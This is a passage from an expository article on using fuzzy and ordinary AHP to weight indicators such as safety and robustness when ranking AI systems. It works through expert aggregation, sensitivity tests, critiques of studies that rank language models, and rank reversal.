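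With the merged judgements of all three experts, safety weighs 1.94 times as much as robustness, and Y scores higher than X, 0.715 to 0.702. Without the third expert, the merged judgement of safety against robustness is √15, or about 3.87, and the weights are 0.680, 0.203 and 0.117. Safety then weighs 3.35 times as much as robustness, and X scores higher than Y, 0.724 to 0.710.

The third expert can decide the outcome without holding an unusual opinion. With the other answers fixed, X wins if he answers above 1.04, because that brings the merged judgement of safety against robustness above 2.5. If he had called the two indicators equally important, Y would still have won, though by less than 0.001, but if he had answered 2, X would have won.

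Both merged matrices easily pass the consistency check, with a CR of 0.015 for the full panel and 0.021 without the third expert. His own matrix fails badly, with a CR of 0.45, because his answers contradict each other. His first and last answers imply that safety is two thirds as important as explainability, but he rated safety five times as important. Merging his answers with the other experts' reduces the inconsistency, so the full panel's matrix still passes.

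The winner depends on how the analyst handles this contradiction. If she excludes the third expert for inconsistency, X wins. If she asks him to reconsider and he changes his 5 to 1/2, his CR falls to 0.01 and Y wins by 0.026, twice its original lead.

In *Fuzzy AHP Group Decision Analysis and Its Application*, Meixner asked 114 Austrian students to compare five criteria for choosing energy sources. The students could see their consistency immediately and revise their answers, but 39 still had a CR above 0.10, and Meixner excluded them. The merged matrix for the remaining 75 had a CR of about 0.003. Studies that exclude inconsistent respondents should also report the weights with everyone included, in case those respondents had different priorities.

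### Giving some experts more influence

The analyst may trust some experts more than others. She can then use a weighted geometric mean, in which each judgement x has an exponent α for that expert's share of the influence:

merged judgement = x₁^α₁ × x₂^α₂ × … × xₖ^αₖ

The shares add up to 1. In the hospital's panel, X wins if the third expert's share is below about 0.18 and the other two split the rest equally. Giving him half as much influence as each of the others (a share of 0.20) leaves Y ahead, but giving him a third as much (0.14) puts X ahead.

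Saaty and Özdemir suggest basing the shares on education, years of experience and "level of attainment in society". Social standing seems a poor guide to whether someone understands AI safety. Saaty had earlier proposed a separate hierarchy for weighting the experts, with factors such as expertise, past performance and persuasive ability. Forman and Peniwati point out that somebody then has to make the judgements in that hierarchy. If the experts judge each other, the analyst needs another set of weights to combine those judgements. One way to avoid this is to give everyone equal weight.

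Other methods calculate the shares from the experts' answers. An analyst might give larger shares to experts whose matrices are consistent, or whose opinions are close to the group's. Either rule would reduce the third expert's share here. But a low CR doesn't show that an expert has judged well, and rewarding agreement penalises anyone who has noticed something the others missed.

Castronovo, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Logic Operations For Assessment of Experts' Weight In Fuzzy Rule-Based Systems*, report that no family of methods for weighting experts is best in every application. They proposed a method based on written if–then rules and tried it on four open-source language models that could act as artificial experts. The rules used each model's multilingual performance, computing requirements and openness. Changing the rules changed the ranking of the models, but because the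 rules are written down, readers can see why one expert counts for more than another.

### Turning a panel into a fuzzy number

In fuzzy AHP, the analyst can use the spread of a triangular fuzzy number to represent disagreement. A common rule is to take the lowest answer as l, the geometric mean as m and the highest answer as u. The panel's judgement of safety against robustness becomes (0.33, 1.71, 5). Without the third expert it would be (3, 3.87, 5).

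The rule lets a single outlier set one end of the triangle. Adding experts can widen the range but never narrow it, so a panel of twenty will usually produce a wider range than a panel of three. If the analyst treats the two unanimous answers as exact and applies Buckley's method, the fuzzy weight of safety is (0.228, 0.574, 1.225), and its upper end exceeds the maximum possible weight of 1. Without the third expert, the fuzzy weight is (0.579, 0.680, 0.797).

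The outlier also affects the final weights. With all three experts, defuzzifying by the centroid gives weights of 0.557, 0.329 and 0.114 and increases Y's lead from 0.013 to 0.021. The experts' answers haven't changed, so the larger lead comes entirely from the shape of the triangles.

Meixner avoided the problem by taking geometric means of the lower and upper values too, and accepted that this loses some information. On the narrow scale described earlier, the panel's three answers are (2, 3, 4), (4, 5, 6) and (1/4, 1/3, 1/2), which merge into (1.26, 1.71, 2.29). None of the experts' original answers (3, 5 and 1/3) falls inside this merged triangle. Its width reflects the average vagueness of the individual answers but not the disagreement between them.

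A third option is to calculate each expert's weights first and then report their minimum, mean and maximum, as *Transforming AHP Group Decisions into Fuzzy Priorities* proposes. The result for safety is (0.342, 0.566, 0.709). An outlier still sets one end of the range, but the range can't go above 1, and both ends are weights from individual experts.

### How many experts, and which ones?

Researchers disagree about how many experts a panel should have. Saaty and Özdemir advise using no more than seven or eight, and think one experienced expert may be better than a group that dilutes her accuracy. Vinogradova-Zinkevič recommends at least seven for collective decisions. In *Ensuring Consistency in Group Decision Making*, Bilquise and Ibrahim (2025) reviewed 71 studies that used a related method, in which experts rate each indicator directly instead of comparing indicators in pairs. They write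 that researchers often recommend at least three experts.

The argument for an upper limit of seven experts is weak. Saaty and Özdemir partly rely on a model of juries in which seven members make the fewest errors when their verdict has to be unanimous. A panel that weights indicators doesn't need to be unanimous, and its weights can't be correct or incorrect in the way a verdict can.

Treating the panel as a survey sample gives much larger numbers. *What Is the Appropriate Sample Size to Run Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2016) simulated respondents who compared three items and calculated how many were needed to estimate each weight to within 5%. Nineteen were enough when the true weights were equal, but more than 400 were needed when the weights were 0.058, 0.278 and 0.663, partly because 5% of 0.058 is a very small margin.

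These simulated respondents all had the same underlying opinion and differed only through random error. The error was typically large enough to turn a 3 into a 2 or a 4.5, but real experts can differ by much more, as the hospital's panel does. More respondents reduce random error, but they can't correct a biased choice of panel. For example, a panel of fifty safety researchers would give a precise estimate only of what safety researchers think.

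There is some evidence from AI that the choice of participants affects the weights. *Enhancing Decision Support Systems Through AI-Driven Adaptive Weighting Methods* (Misita and Papic, 2025) describes a study by Heinrich and colleagues in which 69 participants used ordinary AHP to compare criteria for AI decision-support systems in high-risk industrial forecasting. On average, participants gave system performance a weight of 0.47 and transparency 0.23. The more experienced users gave transparency especially little weight, while the less experienced ones gave it more. Inviting only experienced users would therefore lower the weight for transparency, even if everyone answered carefully.

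There is less evidence on repeatability. Vinogradova-Zinkevič cites a case in which scientific experts assessed the same project in two parallel evaluations. They had the same technical specifications and criteria, and similar information, but reached opposite conclusions. One case can't show how often this happens. A direct test for AI would be to ask two independently chosen panels to weight the same indicators, then ask each panel again a few months later.

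### Testing whether the ranking holds

Sensitivity analysis shows how much a result changes when its inputs change. The easiest version varies one weight and adjusts the others in proportion. Under the full panel's weights, the weight on safety would have to rise from 0.574 to 0.634 for X to win. An analyst who varied it by only 10% in each direction would stop at 0.631 and report that the ranking was stable. Reporting the switching point is more informative, because readers can then judge whether 0.634 is plausible.

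Leaving out one expert at a time tests the dependence on the panel directly.

| Expert left out | Merged judgement, safety against robustness | Safety | Robustness | Explainability | Winner and lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.71 | 0.574 | 0.296 | 0.130 | Y by 0.013 |
| First | 1.29 | 0.535 | 0.332 | 0.133 | Y by 0.024 |
| Second | 1.00 | 0.498 | 0.367 | 0.135 | Y by 0.034 |
| Third | 3.87 | 0.680 | 0.203 | 0.117 | X by 0.014 |

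This takes only a few minutes, even for a panel of ten. If the winner changes, the study should say so beside the ranking.

Monte Carlo simulation changes many judgements at random and repeats the calculation thousands of times. Vinogradova-Zinkevič moved judgements up or down by one step and discarded any matrix whose CR exceeded 0.10. When she combined several experts' fuzzy matrices, the indicator with the highest weight remained first in 99.4% to 100% of trials, depending on how she combined them.

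That is reassuring about small slips, but it doesn't test what would happen with different experts. If each expert on the hospital's panel moves their answer on safety against robustness one step up or down, Y wins in all eight possible combinations. But if the analyst draws new panels of three at random from the same experts, allowing repeats, X wins in 8 of the 27 possible draws. The second test better shows how much the result depends on the panel, although three experts are too few for a reliable percentage.

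Simulation can also make poor judgements look reliable. Misita and Papic combined it with a machine-learning model to produce what they call robust weights for performance, cost and transparency. Their user rated performance 7 against cost and cost 5 against transparency, which implies 35 for performance against transparency, but the user rated that comparison 3. The CR of these answers is about 0.68. The simulation added random variation to the weights calculated from these answers, and the final weights were similar to the initial ones. That similarity can't show which of the contradictory answers the user meant.

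Consensus measures describe how far the experts agree. A common one is Kendall's coefficient of concordance, W, which compares their rankings of the indicators. For m experts and n indicators,

W = 12S/[m²(n³ − n)]

To find S, the analyst totals each indicator's ranks, subtracts the average total from each total, squares the differences and adds the squares. W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if the totals are all equal. In the hospital's panel, the totals are 4 for safety, 5 for robustness and 9 for explainability, so S is 14 and W is 0.78.

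W is high here mostly because the experts all rank explainability last, which does not affect the choice between X and Y. They disagree about the one comparison that does affect it. Even with a high W, it is therefore still necessary to check how the result changes when each expert is left out in turn.

Saaty and Özdemir suggest comparing each expert's weights with the group's, which also shows who disagrees. One way to do this is to adapt the compatibility index from Ahmed's simulations, using the ratios of an expert's weights in place of the judgements. A value of 1 means a perfect match, and the three experts get 1.02, 1.09 and 1.21. The analyst could then ask the third expert for his reasons, since he may know of attacks on the hospital's systems that the others haven't heard about.

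Some procedures instead adjust the most distant judgements until the panel reaches a target level of consensus. As with automatic consistency repair, the final matrix may no longer represent anyone's opinion. If a large panel divides into camps, reporting weights for each camp is more honest. In *AHP Group Decision Making and Clustering*, Meixner, Haas and Pöchtrager (2016) used cluster analysis to find groups of decision-makers with similar evaluations.

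### Defending the dependence on experts

Defenders of AHP reply that the weights are supposed to depend on the experts. Saaty described the method as objective mathematics for processing "inescapably subjective and personal preferences". Misita and Papic consider subjectivity an advantage when one person is deciding, because the weights then fit that person's priorities. Giving every indicator the same weight is also a judgement about importance, and pairwise comparisons at least record such judgements so that others can challenge them.

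This is a good defence when the panel has the authority to decide. The hospital is entitled to choose a system by its own staff's priorities, and different staff might reasonably choose differently. The defence is less convincing for a public ranking of AI systems, whose readers never agreed to be represented by the panel. The publisher has to justify its choice of experts as well as report their answers.

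The study must also publish enough detail for readers to see how the result depends on the experts. A merged matrix isn't enough, because a combined judgement of 1.71 could come from three experts who all consider safety slightly more important, or from three who disagree, with answers of 3, 5 and 1/3. Readers need each expert's complete answers, the wording of the questions, the scale and the rule for combining the answers. They also need the systems' scores, any weights given to the experts, and a record of the answers that the analyst changed or excluded. They can then leave out an expert or substitute their own judgements and see whether the top-ranked system changes.

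Readers should also know how the organisers chose the panel, who declined to take part, and whether any member works for a company whose system is being compared. Confidentiality can limit what is disclosed. Vinogradova-Zinkevič, for example, did not publish her experts' assessments because they were sensitive. Removing names would often be enough to protect the experts, although in a panel of three, colleagues might still guess who gave which answer.

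## Studies that scored AI systems with these weights

Researchers have used AHP and its fuzzy versions to score language models, teaching material generated by language models, and AI tools for health care. Most of these studies use expert opinion for both the weights and the scores, which makes it hard to tell whether the final ranking is right. A few had correct answers to compare with, including one that used a language model in place of the experts.

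### The trustworthiness of seven language models

*Trustworthiness Evaluation of Large Language Models Using Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Aksoy, Adem and Dağdeviren, 2025) ranks seven language models on fairness, robustness, integrity (protection against tampering), explainability and safety. These five indicators come from FRIES, an earlier trust score for machine-learning models and datasets. FRIES takes a plain average of the five indicator scores.

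Seven experts with backgrounds in computer science and statistics compared the indicators. The researchers chose the experts for their qualifications, publications and experience in areas such as language model development and responsible AI. The panel ranged from early-career researchers to senior academics, and each member answered alone.

The experts could use hesitant terms, such as "at least high importance". The scale has seven terms, numbered from 0 (no importance) to 6 (absolute importance), so "at least high" covers 4 to 6. When the experts compared fairness with robustness, one gave 5 to 6 and another gave 0 to 3. The researchers averaged the lower ends of all seven ranges to get 2.86 and the upper ends to get 5. They did the same for fairness against the other three indicators and averaged the four results. This gave fairness an overall range of 2.89 to 4.71, with a midpoint of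 3.80. Each indicator's weight is its midpoint divided by the sum of all five midpoints.

Fairness received the highest weight and explainability the lowest, but this method keeps weights close together. If each answer and its reverse add up to 6, the five midpoints total 15 and fairness has a weight of about 0.25, compared with 0.20 under equal weighting. Even an indicator that every expert rated absolutely more important than all the others would get only 0.40.

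The method also discards the hesitation it is meant to record. The range for "at least high" has a midpoint of 5, the same value as a definite "very high", so both answers affect the weights equally.

The same seven experts then rated each model from 1 to 10 on every indicator, giving their opinions rather than benchmark results. The researchers averaged the ratings and applied the weights.

| Model | Weighted score |
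|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.77 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.82 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 5.63 |
| Llama 3.1 | 5.38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.30 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.99 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 4.94 |

Some of the gaps between the models' scores are too small to mean much. Each model received 35 ratings, and raising one rating by a point adds only about 0.03 to the total. Two more rating points would have put Mistral Large 2 level with DeepSeek V3 or slightly ahead. The article ranks DeepSeek last in its discussion but second from last in its conclusion.

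Aksoy and colleagues tested the ranking under 11 sets of weights. They gave each of the five indicators a weight of 0.99 and then 0.90, dividing the rest equally among the other four, and also tried equal weights. GPT-4o came first every time. When one indicator has 0.99 of the weight, a model can win only if no other model has a higher average rating on that indicator. GPT-4o must therefore have been first or joint first on all five, so it would have led under any weights, and the fuzzy AHP could affect only the order of the other six models.

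The experts' ratings may partly reflect familiarity. GPT-3.5 was the oldest of the seven models but came second, and Aksoy and colleagues suggest that trust may depend on how long a model has been in use. An effect of familiarity would be reasonable in a survey of reputation, but it is a problem if readers take the scores as measurements of safety or robustness. DeepSeek V3, for example, received 3.00 for safety, but readers cannot tell from that score how often it gave harmful answers.

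The article's best feature is that it prints every expert's comparisons and ratings, so readers can leave out an expert and recalculate. They can also see that the calculation is a plain average, although the discussion describes better-informed judgements as carrying more weight. The article lists its single panel and lack of task-based tests as limitations. Newer models have superseded all seven in the ranking, so it is no longer a guide to which model to use.

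### Lectures from five language models

Jović, Domazet and colleagues (2026), in *An Integrated AHP–Fuzzy AHP Evaluation Framework for Large Language Models*, compared ordinary and fuzzy weights. They gave five models the same prompts to write a lecture on each of three software engineering topics: microservices (building software from small, separate services), requirements analysis and software testing. Eight experts in software engineering, AI, education and mathematics, with 5 to 18 years' experience, evaluated the 15 lectures on six indicators.

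The fuzzy version starts with Chang's synthetic extents but replaces the degree of possibility, the step that can produce zero weights. Instead, it turns each extent (l, m, u) into a single number with the formula

½[λu + m + (1 − λ)l]

Here λ is an "optimism index" from 0 to 1, and a higher value gives more influence to the upper end. The table shows the fuzzy weights for λ = 0.5. The middle column gives the result of summing the rows of the same matrix without fuzzy numbers.

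| Indicator | Ordinary AHP | Row sums, no fuzzy numbers | Fuzzy AHP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.405 | 0.331 | 0.319 |
| Depth | 0.174 | 0.195 | 0.208 |
| Examples | 0.174 | 0.195 | 0.198 |
| Teaching clarity | 0.174 | 0.195 | 0.189 |
| Visual presentation | 0.048 | 0.060 | 0.062 |
| Language style | 0.027 | 0.024 | 0.025 |

The fuzzy weights are more even than the ordinary AHP weights mainly because the two methods combine the matrix entries differently, although Jović and colleagues attribute the change to the uncertainty in the experts' judgements. Both sets of published weights follow from a matrix in which accuracy rates 3 against depth, examples and clarity, 7 against presentation and 9 against style. Depth, examples and clarity rate equally against one another, 5 against presentation and 7 against style, while presentation rates 3 against style. The published ordinary AHP weights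 match a calculation that divides each column by its total and then averages the rows, whereas the fuzzy version adds up the rows. That difference alone lowers the weight of accuracy from 0.405 to 0.331, and the fuzzy numbers lower it only a little further, to 0.319.

The fuzzy numbers give different weights to depth, examples and clarity, although the experts had judged them equally important. The study used the wide scale described earlier, on which "equal" is (1, 1, 3) and gives more weight to whichever indicator the analyst lists first. Depth came first, so it gained weight, while clarity came last and lost some. If the analysts had listed clarity first of the three, it would have received the 0.208.

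The experts rated each lecture by choosing one of three to five quality levels for each indicator, such as "completely accurate" or "minor inaccuracies". Each level already had a value from pairwise comparisons, which for accuracy was 0.503 at the top level and 0.260 at the next. A lecture's score is the sum of each indicator's weight multiplied by the value of the chosen level. One expert gave GPT-4o's microservices lecture the top level for everything except depth and examples, where it got the second level. It scored 0.434 out of a possible 0.525.

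Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on all three topics with both kinds of weights. On software testing, the other systems also ranked in the same order with both.

| Model | Ordinary AHP | Fuzzy AHP |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.469 | 0.419 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.368 | 0.355 |
| GPT-4o | 0.340 | 0.320 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.314 | 0.311 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.301 |

The choice of experts mattered more than the choice between ordinary and fuzzy AHP. With ordinary AHP weights, Claude and Gemini keep the top two places whichever expert the analyst leaves out, but Llama overtakes DeepSeek when the second expert is left out.

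The experts disagreed sharply about DeepSeek-R1's lecture on microservices. Two rated it completely accurate, while three gave it the second-lowest level for accuracy. Their overall scores ranged from 0.131 to 0.525. Averaging them gave DeepSeek 0.261 but didn't settle who was right. The experts could have listed the technical errors they found and looked them up.

The eight opinions may also not have been independent. Three of the experts gave identical scores to all five models on microservices. Jović and colleagues interpret this kind of agreement as a shared view, but it could also mean that the experts had talked to each other. The researchers say they took the arithmetic mean of the experts' comparisons, but the published matrices for the quality levels contain only whole numbers from the scale and their reciprocals, which averages of eight separate answers would seldom produce.

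The paper's stability tests are fairly weak. Changing the leading weights by 10% to 20% produced only minor changes among closely ranked models. Ranking all 25 quality levels by weight under ordinary AHP and five values of λ gave rank correlations of at least 0.977. A high correlation was almost inevitable, because any sensible method ranks "completely accurate" above "minor inaccuracies".

One lecture per topic is also very little to judge a model on. Gemini came last on microservices and second on the other two topics, which could reflect a real weakness or one poor response. The authors acknowledge that they did not validate the results externally. They also acknowledge that the experts gave single numbers, which the analysts made fuzzy afterwards, so the method captured little of the experts' uncertainty.

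### Health care and AI risk

*A comparative study of four large language models in treatment decision-making* compared the models' answers with what doctors did for hip impingement, a condition treated with or without surgery. The researchers used ordinary AHP weights to combine six statistical measures of each model's performance into one score.

| Measure | What it shows | Weight |
|---|---|---|
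| Sensitivity | Share of surgical patients whom the model identified | 0.30 |
| Accuracy | Share of all decisions that matched | 0.25 |
| Precision | Share of the model's surgery recommendations that matched | 0.20 |
| F1 score | Combination of precision and sensitivity | 0.15 |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond what chance would produce | 0.05 |
| Specificity | Share of non-surgical patients whom the model identified | 0.05 |

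The researchers gave sensitivity the highest weight because they thought it most important not to miss a patient who needs surgery. They also drew on the weights in related studies. Because they stated their principle, the weights are easy to challenge. If half the patients needed surgery, a system that recommended it for everyone would score 0.625, while a system that was right about 60% of the patients who needed surgery and 60% of those who didn't would score 0.58. A hospital that wanted to avoid unnecessary operations might therefore want a higher weight for specificity.

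The clinical decisions are a better standard than a panel's general impression of a model, but comparing a model with them only measures its agreement with doctors, not whether the patients would have done better with the model's recommendation.

*Evaluation of trustworthy artificial intelligent healthcare applications using multi-criteria decision-making approach* (Alsalem, Alamoodi and colleagues, 2024) had no such standard. It ranked 50 AI health apps on seven attributes of trustworthy AI. Transparency received the highest weight, 0.174, and human agency and oversight the lowest, 0.106. The weights came from a fuzzy version of the direct-rating method that Bilquise and Ibrahim reviewed, which is related to fuzzy AHP but is not a form of it.

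The apps' ratings, given in words such as "high" and "very low", came from an earlier study. Alsalem and colleagues criticised that study's subjective approach as open to bias and inconsistency, but still used its ratings as their data. Their new weights changed how much each rating counted but could not correct a wrong rating.

AHP can also rank risks instead of systems. *Decision Matrix for Prioritizing Generative AI Risks in Higher Education* ranked 24 risks for universities on six criteria, with academic integrity among the top priorities. The researchers screened about 200 records and used 29 sources to define the criteria, risks and severity scales. They kept the CR at or below 0.10 and released their comparison matrices and weights, so a university that worries more about privacy than cheating can change the relevant judgements and recalculate the ranking. The new ranking would probably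 be more useful to that university than the original.

### A language model as the judge

He, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process*, replaced the expert panel with a language model. They tested the results on JudgeBench, a set of paired answers to questions in subjects such as mathematics, programming, physics and law. One answer in each pair is known to be better, so they could count how often each method picked it. The test used 620 pairs, 350 from GPT-4-class models and 270 from Claude 3-class models.

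In direct scoring, the judge gives each answer one overall score. In the AHP versions, it compares a list of criteria for that type of question in pairs on the Saaty scale, and the geometric mean method (for fuzzy AHP) or the eigenvector (for ordinary AHP) turns the comparisons into weights. The answer with the higher weighted score wins.

For fuzzy AHP, the judge also states its confidence in each comparison, as a number γ from 0 to 1. A program converts the comparison to a triangular fuzzy number and then moves both ends towards the middle:

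l′ = l + (m − l)γ

u′ = u − (u − m)γ

With a confidence of 0.8, the triangle (2, 3, 4) becomes (2.8, 3, 3.2), and with a confidence of 1 it becomes the ordinary number 3. This addresses a weakness of published scales, which fix the spread for each phrase. It works only if the stated confidence reflects how reliable each judgement is, since a judge that reported 0.9 for every comparison would narrow its guesses as much as its best judgements.

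The spread has little effect on the weights. If the hospital's expert had stated a confidence of 0.8 for all three answers, this procedure would give weights of 0.648, 0.230 and 0.122, the same to three decimal places as ordinary AHP. Fuzzy and ordinary AHP should therefore choose different answers mainly when their scores are very close.

He and colleagues accepted matrices with a CR of up to 0.15 instead of the usual 0.10. If the CR was higher, a program looked for comparisons that were far from the values implied by the others and replaced them with those values. It also adjusted the mirror entries and kept all values within the Saaty scale. If the CR was still above 0.15 after a limited number of corrections, the program discarded the matrix and requested new comparisons from the judge.

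Automatic repair is easier to defend here than with human experts, because the aim is to pick the better answer rather than to represent somebody's priorities. But the repaired comparison keeps the confidence the judge stated for the original. If the judge was very sure of an answer that the program then replaced, the new value gets a narrow spread that nobody chose for it. The paper also doesn't report how many matrices needed repair, so readers can't tell how much the result depends on repair.

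Ordinary and fuzzy AHP used the same repaired matrices, so few other differences affect the comparison. The table shows the percentage of pairs that four judges got right when they scored answers from 1 to 10. The gpt-oss models come from OpenAI and the Qwen models from Alibaba.

| Judge | Direct scoring | Ordinary AHP | Fuzzy AHP | Fuzzy AHP's gain over ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 69.8 | 74.5 | 75.4 | About 5 pairs |
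| gpt-oss-120b | 75.8 | 80.5 | 81.0 | About 3 pairs |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.7 | 81.4 | 83.6 | About 13 pairs |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 87.4 | 83.7 | 85.5 | About 11 pairs |

One percentage point is about six pairs. For gpt-oss-20b, fuzzy AHP got about 34 more pairs right than direct scoring, but ordinary AHP got about 29 more. Fuzzy AHP did better than ordinary AHP with all four judges, which is some evidence in its favour. However, the gains of three and five pairs could be due to chance, and all four judges saw the same questions, so their results aren't fully independent. Testing the larger gains properly would require the number of pairs on which the two methods disagreed, which the published totals don't show.

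According to the abstract, both versions of AHP consistently outperform direct scoring, but the results do not support this. Qwen3.5-35B, the most accurate judge, did best with direct scoring, and Qwen3.5-9B did slightly worse with ordinary AHP than with direct scoring. When Qwen3.5-35B scored answers from 1 to 5 instead, fuzzy AHP beat direct scoring by 86.2% to 85.7%, a difference of about three pairs. He and colleagues suggest that stronger models may already balance the criteria well without being guided through them. They recommend direct scoring for the strongest judges on well-defined tasks.

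The results for individual subjects are even less certain. Many subjects have only 11 pairs from each group of models, so a single pair changes the result by nine percentage points.

The experiment also lacks a version with equal weights. In direct scoring, the judge gives one overall judgement, while in AHP the judge considers several criteria separately and the criteria are then weighted. The weaker judges' gain could come entirely from considering the criteria separately. Running the same criteria with equal weights would show whether the pairwise comparisons added anything, and it would take less work than AHP.

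He and colleagues also combined the AHP score with the direct score in a method they call DualJudge. The AHP score's share of the total is

α = e^(−7 × CR)

A CR of 0.05 gives the AHP score a share of 0.70, and a CR of 0.15 gives it 0.35. With a CR of 0, the direct score has no influence. Answering "equal" every time also gives a CR of 0, so the formula can rely entirely on comparisons that involved no thought. The combination still did well in practice. When the judges scored answers from 1 to 10, its best results were 77.6% for gpt-oss-20b, 82.1% for gpt-oss-120b and 84.1% for Qwen3.5-9B, all higher than either score alone. For Qwen3.5-35B it reached 87.2%, just below direct scoring.

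Another way to do without experts is to calculate the comparisons from data. *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026) fills the comparison matrix with ratios based on Jensen–Shannon distances, which measure how much two probability distributions differ. Anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same weights. But a statistical distance is not a judgment of importance, so a hospital, for example, would still have to decide whether the weights matched its priorities.

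### Who judged, and what could show they were wrong

The studies differ most in whether anything outside the judges' own opinions could have contradicted the result.

| Study | Source of the weights | Source of the scores | Published detail | Outside standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aksoy and colleagues | Seven experts | The same experts | Each expert's comparisons and ratings | None |
| Jović and colleagues | Eight experts | The same experts | Weights, some merged matrices and many individual choices | None |
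| *A comparative study of four large language models in treatment decision-making* | A clinical principle and earlier studies | Statistics on the models' decisions | Weights and the reasons for them | Doctors' decisions |
| He and colleagues | A language model | The same language model | Code and accuracy by subject | Known better answers |

Having the same panel weight the indicators and rate the models lets an expert's preference count twice. Someone who likes a particular model can rate it highly and also give more weight to the qualities it is known for. Aksoy and colleagues defend using one panel by saying that suitable experts are hard to find, but they could have had some members weight the indicators and the rest rate the models.

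The researchers could have scored parts of both expert studies against an outside standard by counting harmful answers, measuring performance on altered questions or checking the lectures for errors. They would then have needed experts only for the weights, where expert judgement is hardest to replace.

Even a good standard for the scores doesn't show that the weights are right. JudgeBench comes closest to showing this, because better weights should lead to more correct choices, but it uses questions where everyone can accept that one answer is better. The hospital has no such answer for systems A and B. It could let its staff use both for a month without telling them which had scored higher, then ask which one they wanted to keep. If they chose A, the hospital would need to reconsider the expert's weights.

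## Rank reversal

Suppose a ranking puts system B ahead of system A, but A moves ahead when a third system is added, even though no judgement about A or B has changed. This is rank reversal, which Fedrizzi, Giove and Predella call the "best known and most cited drawback" of AHP. It violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that the order of two options shouldn't depend on a third.

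AI rankings are especially prone to rank reversal because developers often release new models. Whether it can happen depends mostly on how the systems are scored, and less on how experts weight the indicators.

### Belton and Gear's example

*On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies* (Belton and Gear, 1983) contains the first published example of rank reversal. This version of the example compares three AI systems, none of them the hospital's, on three equally weighted indicators. The scores are ratios from pairwise comparisons, with B judged nine times as good as A on safety.

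| | Safety | Robustness | Explainability | Total | Total after adding a copy of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.451 | 0.365 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.470 | 0.289 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.079 | 0.057 |
| Copy of B | 9 | 1 | 9 | | 0.289 |

AHP's original procedure, the distributive mode, divides each indicator's scores by their sum. With A, B and C included, the sums for the three indicators are 11, 11 and 18, so B's total is (9/11 + 1/11 + 9/18)/3 = 0.470, and B ranks first.

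Then somebody releases an exact copy of B under another name. The sums rise to 20, 12 and 27, and B's total falls to (9/20 + 1/12 + 9/27)/3 = 0.289. A's total falls too, but only to 0.365, so A now leads B by much more than B led A before.

Dividing by the sum causes the reversal. B leads A by 8 points on safety and 1 on explainability, and trails by 8 on robustness. With three systems, a point of safety and a point of robustness are worth the same, so those differences cancel out and B ranks above A because of explainability. The copy of B, which is strong on safety and weak on robustness, nearly doubles the safety sum. This nearly halves the value of each safety point but hardly changes the value of a robustness point. Without the division, the average scores would be 6.33 for B and 6 for A, however many copies of B there were.

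An added option can change the ranking without being a copy of an existing one. Schoner (1991), in *Relative Priority Shifts and Rank Reversals in AHP*, starts with two options that tie at 0.5. When he adds a third that is worse than the second on one indicator and equal to it on the other, the first leads the second by 0.383 to 0.350.

Schoner also shows that relative totals are guaranteed to stay the same only if the sums for all the indicators grow in the same proportion. An added system must therefore have the same share of the new sum on every indicator, which almost never happens with real systems. However, if B is at least as good as A on every indicator and better on one, adding a system can't put A ahead, because dividing both scores on an indicator by the same number doesn't change which is higher.

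The distributive mode can even produce circular rankings. Suppose that on three equally weighted indicators, the first system scores 1, 3 and 9, the second scores 9, 1 and 3, and the third scores 3, 9 and 1. If the analyst compares them two at a time, the first beats the second by 0.533 to 0.467, the second beats the third by the same margin, and the third beats the first by the same margin. If she compares all three at once, they tie.

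### When a new system can change the order

If fuzzy AHP only sets the weights, and testers score each system on a fixed scale, adding a new system can't change the others' totals. A fixed scale has end points that don't depend on which systems are compared. For safety, 0 might mean that every test question got a harmful answer, and 1 might mean no harmful answers. The hospital's scores use fixed scales, so its systems A and B keep their totals of 0.693 and 0.717 when other systems are added.

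The protection disappears if the analyst rescales the scores so that the worst system in the comparison gets 0 on each indicator and the best gets 1. Suppose a third system scores 0.1 for safety, 0.7 for robustness and 0.6 for explainability. It is worse than the hospital's system A on all three indicators, so nobody would choose it over A.

| | Fixed scale | Rescaled, two systems | Rescaled, three systems |
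|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.693 | 0.352 | 0.815 |
| System B | 0.717 | 0.648 | 0.648 |
| Third system | 0.299 | | 0.117 |

With two systems, B's safety lead of 0.2 covers the whole range used for rescaling. Adding the third system widens that range to 0.7, so the same lead covers less than a third of it, while A's leads on robustness and explainability still count in full. Any third system with a safety score below about 0.43 would put A ahead of B, provided its other scores were between A's and B's.

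Rank reversal also occurs in methods other than AHP. The methods that *How to support the application of multiple criteria decision analysis?* lists as having rank reversal include weighted sums that rescale their scores internally. *On rank reversal in decision analysis* (2009) adds the Borda–Kendall method, which combines rankings instead of scores.

The expert studies by Aksoy and colleagues and by Jović and colleagues mostly avoid rank reversal, because their experts scored each model on a fixed scale instead of comparing it with the others. Adding another model to either study would not change the existing models' totals, unless seeing the new model made the experts score the others more strictly or more generously.

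### Dividing by the best score

Belton and Gear proposed dividing each indicator's scores by the highest score instead of the sum. This later became AHP's ideal mode. Adding a copy of B can't raise the highest score on any indicator, so in their example B stays ahead of A, by 0.704 to 0.667.

A new system that sets a new best score can still reverse the order. Suppose system D scores 18 on safety, twice B's score, but is as weak as C on the other two indicators. Every other system's safety score is now divided by 18 instead of 9. This lowers B's overall score far more than A's, because A's safety score was already low.

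| | A, B and C | With D, dividing by the new best | With D, dividing by the old best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.667 | 0.648 | 0.667 |
| B | 0.704 | 0.537 | 0.704 |
| C | 0.111 | 0.093 | 0.111 |
| D | | 0.407 | 0.741 |

Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009) answer this in *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process* by having the analyst keep the best scores from the first set of systems and let new systems score above 1. B then stays ahead of A, as the last column shows.

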